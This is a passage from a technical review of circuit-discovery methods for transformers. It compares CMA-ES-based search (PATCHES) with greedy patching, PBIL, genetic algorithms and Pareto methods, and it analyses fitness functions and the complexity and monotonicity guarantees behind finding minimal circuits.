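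| SphereOneMax | 60 | 46 | 100 |
| SphereLeadingOnes | 20 | 77 | 100 |
| SphereLeadingOnes | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| SphereLeadingOnes | 60 | 8 | 100 |

The last column shows results for the remedy that Hamano, Saito and colleagues propose instead. It never failed, but it needed more evaluations than the successful runs with random jumps. On SphereOneMax with 60 variables, for example, it needed 12,408 evaluations, compared with 8,112 for those runs.

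PATCHES is probably less prone to freezing than these tests suggest. A run counted as successful only if the total error fell below 10⁻¹⁰, so the search had to keep shrinking σ to set the real-valued variables precisely, which also narrowed the spread of the binary ones. PATCHES has no real-valued variables. If all its candidates produce the same mask, their ranking is arbitrary, and Hansen's update leaves the logarithm of σ unchanged on average. Still, nothing in the standard algorithm prevents a mean from drifting far from 0.5 relative to its spread. Hansen recommends stopping to reconsider the fitness function when a generation's fitness values are all equal.

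### Keeping both options open

Hamano, Saito and colleagues solve this by setting a minimum probability α, called the margin, for both values of each binary variable. If "on" or "off" is less likely than α after a generation, the algorithm moves the mean towards the cut-off until the rarer value has a probability of exactly α. The rest of CMA-ES stays the same.

The recommended margin is 1/(d·K), where d is the number of components and K is the number of candidates per generation. With 117 components and 40 candidates, the margin is 1 in 4,680, so no mean can be more than about 3.5 spreads from 0.5. If every component were at this limit, an average of one choice per generation would differ from the prevailing mask.

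A margin is hard to set well. Hamano, Saito and colleagues found that every run failed with a very large margin because the variables kept changing. With a margin much smaller than the default, success rates fell as the number of variables grew. Hamano, Uchida and Shirakawa later proved that a lower limit on the spread of integer variables can also stop real-valued variables from converging, but this matters only for problems with both kinds of variable.

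A margin also reopens single choices more often than pairs. Over the 10,000 candidates of a PATCHES run, a component at the limit would still flip about twice. Two particular components at the limit would flip together only once in 22 million candidates if they varied independently. The search would therefore have to remove a cancelling pair early, while both choices were still open, or learn a correlation between them.

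Other methods avoid the cut-off altogether by working with on/off probabilities directly. Population-based incremental learning (PBIL), which Shumeet Baluja published in 1994, stores one probability pᵢ per component. It draws a set of masks from these probabilities, picks the best one, and moves every probability a little towards it:

pᵢ ← (1 − η)·pᵢ + η·bᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if the component is on in the best mask and 0 if it is off, and η is a learning rate. The compact genetic algorithm is even simpler. It draws two masks, compares them, and shifts the probability of each component on which they differ by a small fixed amount towards the better mask.

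In both methods, a single number determines how often a component is on, so there is no separate mean and spread that could become mismatched. A probability can still reach 0 or 1 and stay there. According to Hamano, Saito and colleagues, PBIL prevents this by keeping all probabilities between 1/d and 1 − 1/d. For 117 components, the lower limit is 0.85%, 40 times the margin above. Two given components at the limit would flip together about once in 13,700 draws, so a run of 10,000 candidates would have a fair chance of testing that combination. However, even when the search has settled on a mask, 63% of the candidates would still contain at least one stray change.

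These simpler methods treat components as independent. If keeping both P and Q works as well as removing both, but keeping only one fails, separate probabilities can't represent this link. At 50% each, half of the masks contain only one of the two. A covariance matrix can represent the link, which is the main theoretical reason to prefer CMA-ES.

Another option is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of masks and creates new ones by combining and altering the old. *TraceNAS* (2026) does this to shrink language models rather than to find circuits. It recombines ranges of neighbouring transformer blocks from existing masks and flips individual choices at random. Components that work together can then pass to a new mask together, without any explicit record of their correlation. Van Breda and Acar report no comparison with any of these binary methods, so it is unclear whether CMA-ES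 is the best evolutionary algorithm for this task.

### How much the covariance matrix learns

For 117 components, the covariance matrix has 117 variances and 6,786 covariances, one for each pair. Estimating so many numbers takes a lot of data, which is why Hansen's default rates for the matrix are very low. Van Breda and Acar don't report their rates. If PATCHES used Hansen's defaults with 40 candidates, they would be:

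| What adapts | Rate | Generations to replace about 63% of the old content |
|---|---|---|
| Step-size path p_σ | c_σ = 0.100 | 10 |
| Covariance path p_c | c_c = 0.034 | 30 |
| Covariance matrix Σ | c₁ + c_μ = 0.00014 + 0.00133 = 0.00147 | 680 |

The first 10 of the 250 generations run without the covariance matrix, which leaves 240. Each of these multiplies the weight of the starting matrix by 1 − 0.00147, so at the end its remaining share is

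(1 − 0.00147)^240 ≈ 0.70

About 70% of the matrix would still come from its starting value, which treats all components as independent. The initial pause makes little difference, because ten generations would have replaced only 1.5% of the matrix.

This calculation leaves out the negative weights that Hansen has used by default since 2016. They are set so that the starting matrix doesn't fade as new information is added to it and subtracted from it. Over 240 generations, the additions and subtractions would each carry about 35% of the starting matrix's weight, so the matrix would still change slowly.

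As an idealised case, suppose that both means of a cancelling pair stay at 0.5 and that every selected candidate has both components on or both off. Their numbers in the selected candidates then have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. After 240 generations without negative weights, about 30% of this would have entered the matrix, giving a correlation of roughly 0.2. The share of new candidates that have both components on or both off would have risen only from 50% to 56%. Negative weights might double the correlation, but in a real search the other 115 components would make the signal noisier.

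Even a weak correlation can help once removals have become rare. If each component of the pair is missing from 5% of candidates, independent sampling removes both in one candidate in 400. A correlation of 0.2 raises this to one in 190. But a correlation this strong would have formed only near the end of the run, and only for a pair that mattered consistently throughout the run.

If PATCHES did use the default rates, most of its ability to escape the traps of greedy patching must come from drawing whole masks at random and moving the mean towards the good ones. PBIL does both without a covariance matrix. A run with the matrix disabled for all 250 generations would show how much the matrix contributes, but van Breda and Acar don't report one. Some evidence from a related problem suggests that detailed covariances aren't always necessary. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes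 a method that learns a separate step size for each whole-number variable. On quadratic test problems, this method was competitive with integer versions of CMA-ES, including one with a full covariance matrix.

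## Fitness functions and what they reward

CMA-ES ranks candidates only by fitness, so the fitness function determines which circuit the search moves towards. The function has to combine two conflicting aims, small size and good performance, and the outcome depends on how it weights a loss of performance against the number of components saved.

### The PATCHES formula

PATCHES looks for the circuit C with the lowest value of

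F(C) = |C| + λ · Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)), with λ = 100

|C| is the number of components in the circuit. Sᵢ(C) is the circuit's score on measure i when everything outside it is patched, and Tᵢ is the lowest acceptable score on that measure. A circuit that reaches every threshold pays no penalty, so only its size counts. Below a threshold, the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, and λ sets the price.

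Van Breda and Acar use two kinds of score. One is accuracy, measured by whether the correct symbol is the model's first choice (top-1), among its first two (top-2) or among its first three (top-3). The sum probably includes all three. With every component mean-patched, the power symbol is always among the first three, so an empty circuit would have been perfect on top-3 accuracy alone, yet PATCHES kept 88 components. The other is a single normalised logit score for the correct symbol.

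If scores run from 0 to 1, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the fitness, the same as one extra component. On 100 examples, 0.01 is one wrong answer. Below the threshold, dropping two components therefore improves the fitness even if it causes one more wrong answer, while dropping one component for one more wrong answer leaves the fitness unchanged. If the score sums three accuracies, a formula whose correct symbol slips from first place to fourth can add as much to the fitness as three extra components. Logit scores change more gradually, so dropping a component that contributes only 0.004 improves the fitness even when the circuit is already below the threshold. The fitness thus penalizes lost performance only below the threshold, and the penalty is small enough that a circuit can end up there.

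### What an empty circuit costs

A quick way to check such a formula is to work out the fitness of a circuit with no components at all. Take the logarithm symbol with logit scoring and mean patching. The full model scores 0.31. Van Breda and Acar accept circuits within 0.10 of the full model, which puts the threshold at about 0.21. With everything patched, the score is 0.00, so

F(∅) = 0 + 100 × (0.21 − 0.00) = 21

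The circuit that PATCHES found has 47 components and scores 0.23. It incurs no penalty, so its fitness is 47, where lower is better. Each component adds one point to the fitness, but the penalty can never exceed 21, so the 47 components reduce it by less than half a point each on average. The empty circuit therefore beats this one easily, as would any circuit of up to 25 components, however badly it performed.

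The same calculation for other symbols, again with mean patching, gives mixed results:

| Symbol | Scoring | Fitness of the empty circuit | Fitness of the reported circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log | logits | 21 | 47 |
| tan | logits | 37 | 66 |
| cos | logits | 82 | 77 |
| sin | three accuracies | 213 | 57 |

The empty circuit scores better than nine of the twelve circuits that van Breda and Acar found with logit scoring. Accuracy scoring avoids this problem in the sine example because it adds up three shortfalls, one of which is 0.90.

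The calculation assumes that the logit score is the only measure in the sum, that the threshold is 0.10 below the full model's score, and that scores run from 0 to 1. The published results support the first two assumptions. On the discovery set, seven of the twelve circuits score 0.10 below the full model to two decimals, which is where a search with this threshold would tend to stop. One of the twelve has a top-1 accuracy of zero, which a penalty for low accuracy would have discouraged.

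The scale is more doubtful. If the program measured scores in percentage points, a shortfall of one point would count as much as 100 components, and the empty logarithm circuit would have a fitness of 2,100. This would also explain why none of the twelve circuits falls below its threshold on the discovery set. If a shortfall of 0.01 counted as only one component, going slightly below the threshold should often have improved fitness. The program probably penalised shortfalls much more heavily than the printed formula suggests. PATCHES could in principle have used that formula and never reached the small, failing circuits, but removing components from a circuit that doesn't work at all always improves its fitness under the formula, so the search should have drifted towards them. Van Breda and Acar promise to release their code upon publication, but the University of Amsterdam's record of the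 paper lists neither a journal nor a link to code, so the heavier penalty remains a guess.

A similar objective shows what a safer price looks like. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small. The agent tries to maximise

Φ = w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f), with w = 1 and λ = 5

Here k is the number of connections kept out of K = 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to the divergence with every connection cut. As in PATCHES, only shortfalls from the target are penalized, but size is now a fraction of the total. A shortfall of 0.01 lowers the score by 0.05, as much as keeping 150 more connections, or 5% of the total. In PATCHES as printed, the same shortfall counts as much as one component out of 117, or 0.85%. With a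 target of 0.9, the empty circuit scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 under Khadka's function, while keeping everything scores at least 0 if it reaches the target. In PATCHES, λ would have to be above 47 / 0.21 ≈ 224 for the 47-component logarithm circuit to beat the empty one.

### Accuracy or logits

The choice of score can decide whether a circuit counts as working. The 47-component logarithm circuit passes on logits, and van Breda and Acar count it as correct, but its top-1 accuracy on held-out formulas is 0.00, compared with 0.31 for the full model. The circuit nearly always ranks the logarithm second, and would never produce it if the most likely symbol were chosen each time. Because the logit score is an average, a circuit can pass by giving the right symbol a moderate score on every formula, while the full model gives it a high score on some formulas and a low one on others.

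Van Breda and Acar recommend accuracy because a transformer writes its formula one symbol at a time, and a small shift in the logits can change which symbol comes next. Accuracy also gave the smaller circuit in seven of their twelve comparisons, each of which held the symbol and patching method fixed.

Accuracy is a coarse measure. A change that moves the right symbol from tenth place to fourth changes none of the three accuracies. This could matter most at the start, when many of the random circuits fail on every formula. These circuits all receive the same penalty, so their ranking depends only on size, and the search moves towards smaller circuits whether or not they are closer to working. Logit scores could still separate the circuits that nearly work from those that are far from working.

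Other researchers favour logits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how models represent the difference between living and non-living things. It uses a normalised logit difference as its main measure, on the grounds that accuracy alone is not enough to identify a good circuit.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the two kinds of measure disagree. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found for four language-model tasks. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on unseen prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. On three of the tasks, doing worse meant matching the full model's answers, right or wrong, less often. On the fourth, which asks for a later year, it meant giving a valid year less often. Logit differences and probability differences also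 favoured the worse circuit in some pairs.

These reversals mean that a more powerful search can't be relied on to find circuits that are better by a measure it wasn't optimising. They don't prove that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because matching answers is only one aspect of behaviour and ignores how confident the model was. A small change can flip a close decision, while a much larger change elsewhere leaves the answer the same. The stand-in values also affect which circuit KL divergence favours. When Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a known circuit for the year task and compared the results, KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs with resample patching and in 53.4% with zero patching.

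### Circuits that do better than the model

The PATCHES fitness function penalises a circuit for scoring too low but never for scoring too high, whereas Van Breda and Acar define faithfulness as staying within 0.10 of the full model in either direction. One of their logarithm circuits, a 50-component circuit from a search with accuracy scoring, has a top-1 accuracy of 0.66 on held-out formulas, while the full model reaches only 0.31. The gap of 0.35 is more than three times what their definition allows, but they count the circuit as correct.

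They see such improvements as a sign that the circuit is specialised and that the rest of the model interferes with it. In a separate test, they took formulas for which the full model failed to put the right symbol among its first three choices, and ran each circuit alone. The circuits recovered up to 23.2% of these failures. However, patching the rest of the model might simply make it more likely to predict a logarithm, whatever the input. The formulas used to score the circuit all contain a logarithm, so this bias would look like skill. Running the circuit on formulas without logarithms would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a circuit that is right twice as often as the model describes the model poorly, because it leaves out whatever causes the model's mistakes.

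A fitness function that matched the definition would replace each penalty with

λ · max(0, |Sᵢ(C) − Sᵢ(M)| − 0.10)

where M is the full model. On the discovery set, the circuit of 50 components exceeds the model's top-1 accuracy by 0.31 and its top-2 accuracy by 0.38. Its fitness would rise from 50 to 50 + 21 + 28 = 99, so the search would probably have settled on a different circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a good overall score can hide failures on individual inputs, so even a two-sided limit on averages can miss them. If the model gets 31 of 100 formulas right and the circuit gets a different 31 right, their accuracies are identical although they differ on 62 formulas. Detecting such differences requires comparing the circuit with the model on each input, as KL divergence does.

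### Completeness is checked afterwards

The fitness function in PATCHES does not reward completeness, which van Breda and Acar test only after the search. One sine circuit found with resample patching failed this test because top-3 accuracy was still 0.28 after they removed the circuit, just above their limit of 0.25.

The fitness function could include a penalty such as λ · max(0, S(M∖C) − 0.25), where S(M∖C) is the score of the full model with the circuit patched out. Every candidate would then need a second run of the model on all the examples, which would double the computation in a search that already tests 10,000 masks. The circuits would also be larger, because they would have to include backup components. Addition still works even when everything is resample-patched, so probably no circuit for it could bring the score down to 0.25.

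Khadka also leaves completeness out of the objective and tests it later. Across seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, removing the circuit reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour was essentially gone. A search can therefore find complete circuits without a reward for completeness. But these circuits were fairly large, with 480 to 1,175 connections, and a search that favours small circuits more strongly may find less complete ones.

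### KL divergence plus a size penalty

The most common alternative drops the threshold and adds a size penalty directly to the KL divergence. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use this objective to learn how to translate circuits from a small model to a larger one:

L = KL(full model ‖ patched model) + λ · (average mask value)

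These mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which allows gradient descent. A component with a value of 0.7 contributes a mixture of 70% of its normal output and 30% of the stand-in. With on/off masks, the average mask value is |C|/d, where |C| is the number of components in the circuit and d is the total number of components. An evolutionary search could use the same formula.

For PATCHES, the main change would be that every difference from the full model counts, including differences that improve accuracy. Removing a component would pay off only if it raised the divergence by less than λ/d. The user could no longer ask for a particular level of faithfulness, however, and would have to try different values of λ to see what came out. The empty circuit could still win. It beats a circuit C whenever

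KL(∅) − KL(C) < λ · |C| / d

so λ has to be small enough for the behaviour in question.

### A hard threshold

A search can also reject every circuit that fails a set threshold and look for the smallest one that passes. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) accepts a circuit in Qwen3-1.7B only if its KL divergence is less than 0.2 times the divergence with everything patched. An empty circuit has everything patched, so its ratio is exactly 1 and it fails. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* similarly picks the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

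A hard threshold would suit CMA-ES because the algorithm needs only a ranking. All passing circuits could rank ahead of all failing ones, with the passing circuits ordered by size and the failing ones by how far they fall short of the threshold, which would remove the need for λ. Without an order among failing circuits, the search would have no way to tell candidates apart if the whole first generation failed. The rule would still favor a single smallest circuit and miss larger irreducible ones, a limitation of size penalties that Tsui and colleagues prove in a more general form.

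This approach is weak because a single example can decide the result. The smallest passing circuit usually passes narrowly, perhaps by luck. The soft penalty in PATCHES doesn't prevent this. In a search for posynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y, van Breda and Acar found a circuit of 55 components with a top-1 accuracy of 0.56 on the discovery set, exactly 0.10 below the full model. It scored 0.55 on held-out formulas, so they had to count it as incorrect. Using a stricter threshold in the search than in the final test would allow for some loss of accuracy on held-out data, but the circuits would have a few more components.

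### A Pareto front

A search can also return a whole set of circuits, which avoids having to choose a size penalty or a threshold. The Pareto front is the set of circuits for which no other circuit is smaller without being less faithful, or more faithful without being larger. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) plot a similar curve in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train a transformer in which most weights are zero and compare it with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, a measure of prediction error, and then vary the target. Circuits in the sparse model are about 16 times smaller at any given loss, which they couldn't have shown with only their standard target of 0.15.

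For PATCHES, a front would show the two logarithm circuits side by side, one with 47 components and a logit score of 0.23, the other with 50 components and a score of 0.44. A list of circuit sizes would omit this difference in score. The larger circuit scores higher, but the smaller one is closer to the full model's 0.31, so whether the larger one is an improvement again depends on how one treats circuits that outperform the model.

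Varying λ is not enough to find the whole front. Suppose the best circuits of 10, 20 and 30 components have shortfalls of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02. All three belong on the front. But the circuit of 20 components beats the smaller one only if λ is above 100, and beats the larger one only if λ is below about 56, so no value of λ selects it. Rerunning the search with a different hard threshold can find it, but finding ten points on the front this way would take ten runs, or 100,000 tests at 10,000 masks per run.

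## What theory says about finding the smallest circuit

According to complexity theory, no practical algorithm, including greedy patching and CMA-ES, can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in the worst case. But if adding components never breaks a working circuit, one greedy pass is enough to find an irreducible one, meaning a circuit that stops working if any component is removed. Some evolutionary algorithms also provably match greedy methods on related problems.

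### Intractable in the worst case

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies circuits made of individual neurons in multilayer perceptrons. The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. In the local version, the outputs must match on one given input, and in the global version, on every possible input.

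The local version is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The global version is complete for a class one level higher, Σ₂ᵖ, because checking a circuit requires ruling out failure on every input.

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest circuit is W[1]-hard in the size of the circuit, so under standard assumptions even a circuit of ten neurons can be hard to find in a huge network. The problem stays hard even if the network is also shallow and has few inputs and outputs. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. Versions of the problem that patch neurons with activations from another input are also intractable.

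A fast algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. The algorithm puts the components in any order and uses binary search to choose how many to remove, starting from the first. Removing none leaves a working circuit and removing all of them doesn't, so at some point in the order, removing one more component turns a working circuit into a failing one. The search locates such a component in about log₂ d tests for d components, or seven tests for 117 components. The other components left in the circuit may all be useless, though. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could find an irreducible circuit of any size.

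These results apply to both greedy and evolutionary searches, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. They are also worst-case results, and trained networks might have some structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs concern neurons, so the results carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLP blocks, but not directly to searches over whole heads and blocks.

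### When one greedy pass is enough

A test of whether a circuit is sufficient is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a greedy search that tests each of the d components once returns an irreducible circuit.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the circuit that the search returns, and suppose that some smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes. Pick a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the current circuit Cₜ still contained all of C, and Cₜ∖c failed, since otherwise the search would have removed c. But

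C′ ⊆ C∖c ⊆ Cₜ∖c

so monotonicity requires Cₜ∖c to pass, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning shows that a second sweep would remove nothing, because a component that a larger circuit needs is also needed in any smaller circuit that the search reaches later. Iterative patching therefore gives a free check. If its second sweep removes anything, the test is not monotonic for that model and task. (If it removes nothing, the test may or may not be monotonic.)

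The irreducible circuit need not be the smallest, as the example of a against b, c and d showed. But under monotonicity, some order of removals always leads to the smallest circuit. If the search first tests all the components outside that circuit, it can remove them all, because what remains still contains a working circuit. It then can't remove anything else. The difficulty is choosing the order, since 117 components have about 4 × 10^192 possible orders.

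Monotonicity alone doesn't make this choice easy. Suppose that 30 particular components out of 117 form a working circuit, and that a circuit works if it contains all 30 or has at least 58 components of any kind. This test is monotonic. A search that uses only pass/fail results gets no information about the 30 until it tests a circuit of at most 57 components that contains them all. If the 30 are chosen at random, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 500 billion per test, or 1 in 50 million over 10,000 tests. Greedy patching would almost certainly stop at 58 components, and an evolutionary search would do no better. Real models are probably easier to search than this, and accuracy or logit scores provide more information than a pass or a fail. A search that does well on real circuits must be using that extra information.

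### When adding components breaks a circuit

Without monotonicity, a one-step minimal circuit can be far larger than necessary because it can contain pairs of units that cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues construct a network in which one unit passes the input x, between 0 and 1, to the output, and in each of m other pairs, one unit adds ReLU(x) and the other subtracts it. With zero patching and a test that requires an exact match, greedy patching keeps all 2m + 1 units even though one is enough, and m can be arbitrarily large.

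Without monotonicity, it is also much harder to verify that a circuit is irreducible. For a circuit of 57 components, a monotonic test requires only 57 single removals. If the test isn't monotonic, any of the 2^57 ≈ 1.4 × 10^17 subsets could be a smaller working circuit. Adding a completeness requirement doesn't solve the problem. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* points out that, under the criteria Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal and still contain a smaller circuit that is all three.

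Real language models appear to violate monotonicity often. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to working circuits, their test rejected 83% of the enlarged circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% in Qwen3-8B. This is probably because an added component carries information about the current prompt while the components it normally works with still carry information about another one. The greedy guarantee doesn't cover models that violate monotonicity. These rates don't show how much larger than necessary greedy circuits are in practice.

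### Tests that are monotonic by design

Hadad and colleagues found conditions under which a test is guaranteed to be monotonic. Their test covers a continuous region of inputs and a range of stand-in values for each component, rather than a list of examples with one stand-in value per component. A circuit passes only if its output stays within δ of the full model's output for every combination of input and stand-in values.

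When a component is added to the circuit, it takes its real value instead of a range of replacement values. If the range includes the real value, every case possible for the larger circuit was already possible for the smaller one, so the worst error can't grow. Mean patching uses a single replacement value, the mean, so restoring a component's real value can introduce a new error.

For this argument to work, the region that supplies the stand-ins must contain the region of inputs being tested. The possible activations must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if one input produces certain activations in some components and a second input produces certain activations in others, some input must produce both at once. This condition is hard for a deep network to meet, because when one component feeds directly into another, most combinations of their outputs don't correspond to any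 real input.

Under monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues can also search for the smallest circuit by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. Otherwise it would be contained in a model that fails, which monotonicity rules out. The smallest selection that includes a member of each blocking set is therefore a smallest circuit. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest selection for those sets still gives a lower bound on circuit size. A greedy circuit that matches this bound is provably a smallest circuit, so there is no need to test all the others.

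For d = 117, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Method | Tests | Needs monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | binary search | 7 | no |
| One-step minimal | repeated greedy sweeps | up to 6,903 | no |
| Irreducible | one greedy sweep | 117 | yes |
| Lower bound on the smallest size | blocking sets of up to three components | up to 267,033 | yes |
| Smallest | all blocking sets | up to 2^117 | yes |

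The tests themselves are expensive, because a verification program has to prove that no input in the region breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small vision networks, in which the components were neurons (for MNIST) or convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. In one experiment they used zero patching and required the circuit to hold up under small changes to the images. They compared the certified circuits with circuits from an ordinary greedy search, which checked only sample images:

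| Dataset | Components in the network | Size of ordinary circuits | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Size of certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

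The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit. Certification added at most about three components on average, so most ordinary circuits failed because they were missing only a few components.

In a separate experiment on 50 images of digits, Hadad and colleagues varied the inputs and the stand-ins together and looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound. This is good evidence that greedy search can find the smallest circuit, but the network had only 31 neurons. Transformers remain a major challenge for verification programs, so the method can't yet show whether a circuit from PATCHES or iterative patching is the smallest.

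### Guarantees for evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms have guarantees of their own for choosing subsets. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Subset Selection by Pareto Optimization*, introduced POSS, which treats quality and size as two separate objectives. It keeps an archive of sets, starting with only the empty set, and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a set from the archive at random.
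2. Flip each of its n on/off choices with probability 1/n.
3. Discard the new set if an archived set is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Otherwise add it, and delete any archived sets that it equals or beats on both.

At the end, POSS returns the best archived set with at most k members.

Qian and colleagues analysed it on sparse regression, where the task is to choose k of n variables that best predict another variable. The score f is R², the share of that variable's variance which the chosen variables explain. They proved that POSS needs at most 2ek²n tests on average to find a set with

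f ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × the best possible f

Here γ is the lowest value, over all groups S of at most k variables, of

(sum of the scores of the variables in S, each used alone) / (score of S as a whole)

If variables are worth at least as much separately as together, γ is 1 and the guarantee is 63% of the optimum. Greedy forward selection, which adds the most useful variable at each step, has an equal or weaker guarantee of the same form.

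POSS matches greedy selection because it can build a set the same way, one variable at a time. From any set, adding the right variable closes at least a fraction γ/k of the gap to the optimum, so k such additions leave at most (1 − γ/k)^k ≤ e^(−γ) of the gap. The archive holds at most 2k sets, so each round has a chance of at least 1/(2k) of picking the right set. The chance of then adding the right variable and changing nothing else is at least 1/(en). Each addition therefore takes at most 2ekn rounds on average, and all k take at most 2ek²n on average.

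With this flexibility, the bound for choosing 57 out of 117 variables is about 2.1 million tests, while forward selection needs 5,073. *Faster Guarantees of Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions* (Crawford, 2019) later showed that on the order of nk tests are enough to come close to the 63% guarantee when each addition brings diminishing returns.

POSS can also do strictly better than greedy selection. Qian and colleagues describe a class of regression problems in which the variables lie along a line and their correlation falls exponentially with distance. POSS finds an optimal set for these problems, while forward selection can fail to. But POSS needs a special rule that compares two sets only if they start with the same variable. This rule lets it follow a known step-by-step solution, so the advantage depends on understanding the problem beforehand.

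*On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2015) compares a two-objective search with one that, like the PATCHES fitness function, adds a penalty for missing a target. In one of the problems studied, minimum cost coverage, the goal is to find the lowest-cost set that reaches a required level of coverage, much as circuit search looks for the smallest set that reaches a required score. The two-objective search was exponentially faster at finding an approximate solution to this problem. The paper also gives one instance where greedy search stops at a local optimum while both evolutionary methods reach the global one. Evolutionary search can therefore beat greedy search on such problems, but a penalty like the one in PATCHES may be a poor way to do it.

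### Why these guarantees do not cover CMA-ES

The POSS proof depends on the archive. Once POSS has found a good set of a given size, it replaces that set only with something at least as good, and it can always build on the set it has kept by changing one choice. CMA-ES keeps only a distribution and samples every mask anew. In the first generation of PATCHES, each possible mask has a 1 in 2^117 chance of appearing, so a good one is unlikely to reappear in the next. Saving the best mask separately wouldn't repair the proof, because the search wouldn't continue from it.

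Rounding causes a second problem in CMA-ES, because the probability of making a given single change to a set can shrink towards zero as a choice freezes. In POSS, that probability is at least 1/(en), or 1 in 318 for 117 components. Adding a margin to CMA-ES keeps the probability from vanishing, but CMA-ES still lacks an archive. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) reports that even the classical (1+1) algorithm, which is simpler and has no full archive, achieves good approximations on some problems with diminishing returns. However, that algorithm still keeps its current best set and flips individual choices.

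Finding small circuits is also harder than choosing variables for a regression. Adding a component can lower a circuit's score, whereas adding a variable never lowers R². Components may also work only together, like the AND gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If each of two components scores 0 alone and the pair scores 1, then γ = 0 and the guarantee is 1 − e⁰ = 0% of the optimum. If each component alone achieved 5% of the joint score, γ would be at most 0.1 and the guarantee at most 9.5%. The guarantee would therefore be weak even if researchers used POSS to look for circuits. POSS might still be worth trying, since its archive would approximate the whole Pareto front in one run.

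### One irreducible circuit or all of them

A model may have several irreducible circuits for the same behaviour, and a researcher may want to find them all. Tsui and colleagues prove that methods that score each candidate separately can't do this in general. For any set of at least three components, there is a monotonic test with two or more irreducible circuits on which such a method optimises for something other than finding them all.

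Consider a method that learns a probability q(S) of proposing each circuit S and tries to maximise the expected reward:

Σ q(S) · r(S) ≤ the highest single reward

Always proposing one circuit with the highest reward already reaches this limit, so nothing pushes the method to propose the others. A size penalty makes this worse. If the reward for a passing circuit is 1 − 0.01·|S|, a one-component circuit gets 0.99 and an irreducible three-component circuit gets 0.97, so the best strategy never proposes the larger one, even though it is just as irreducible. Without the penalty, the full model gets the same reward as either circuit.

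Proposing circuits in proportion to their rewards fails for a different reason. Suppose that {a, b} passes. It is irreducible if neither a nor b passes alone, but not if a does. Testing {a, b} gives the same result in both cases, so its reward is the same, and a method that proposes it in the first case will also propose it in the second. The theorem also covers methods that maximise only the chance of passing, since these can propose the full model every time.

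Tsui and colleagues' own method, Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning (MWRL), scores candidates as a group. Under monotonicity, each passing circuit guarantees that every circuit containing it also passes. MWRL rewards a candidate for the circuits that it guarantees will pass and that no other candidate in the group does. A duplicate therefore gets no reward, and neither does a circuit that contains another passing candidate. A large irreducible circuit gets some reward even when the group includes a smaller one.

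In tests on logic formulas with 14 variables and about 18 irreducible solutions each, MWRL found 12.1 of the solutions on average. The best methods that sample in proportion to reward found 4.3, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a size penalty found 1.3.

CMA-ES ranks candidates instead of adding up their rewards, so the theorem doesn't literally apply to it. But PATCHES also computes each mask's fitness separately, and among masks that pass, the smallest always ranks first. CMA-ES's single Gaussian can't converge on two very different circuits at once either, but this isn't a drawback when the goal is to find one small circuit.

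A researcher can find several circuits by running the search repeatedly. Greedy patching works well for this if the test is monotonic, because each irreducible circuit then results from some order of removals. In the example where the circuits are a alone and b, c and d together, a handful of quick runs with random removal orders would probably find both.

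## The direct comparison on a symbolic regression transformer

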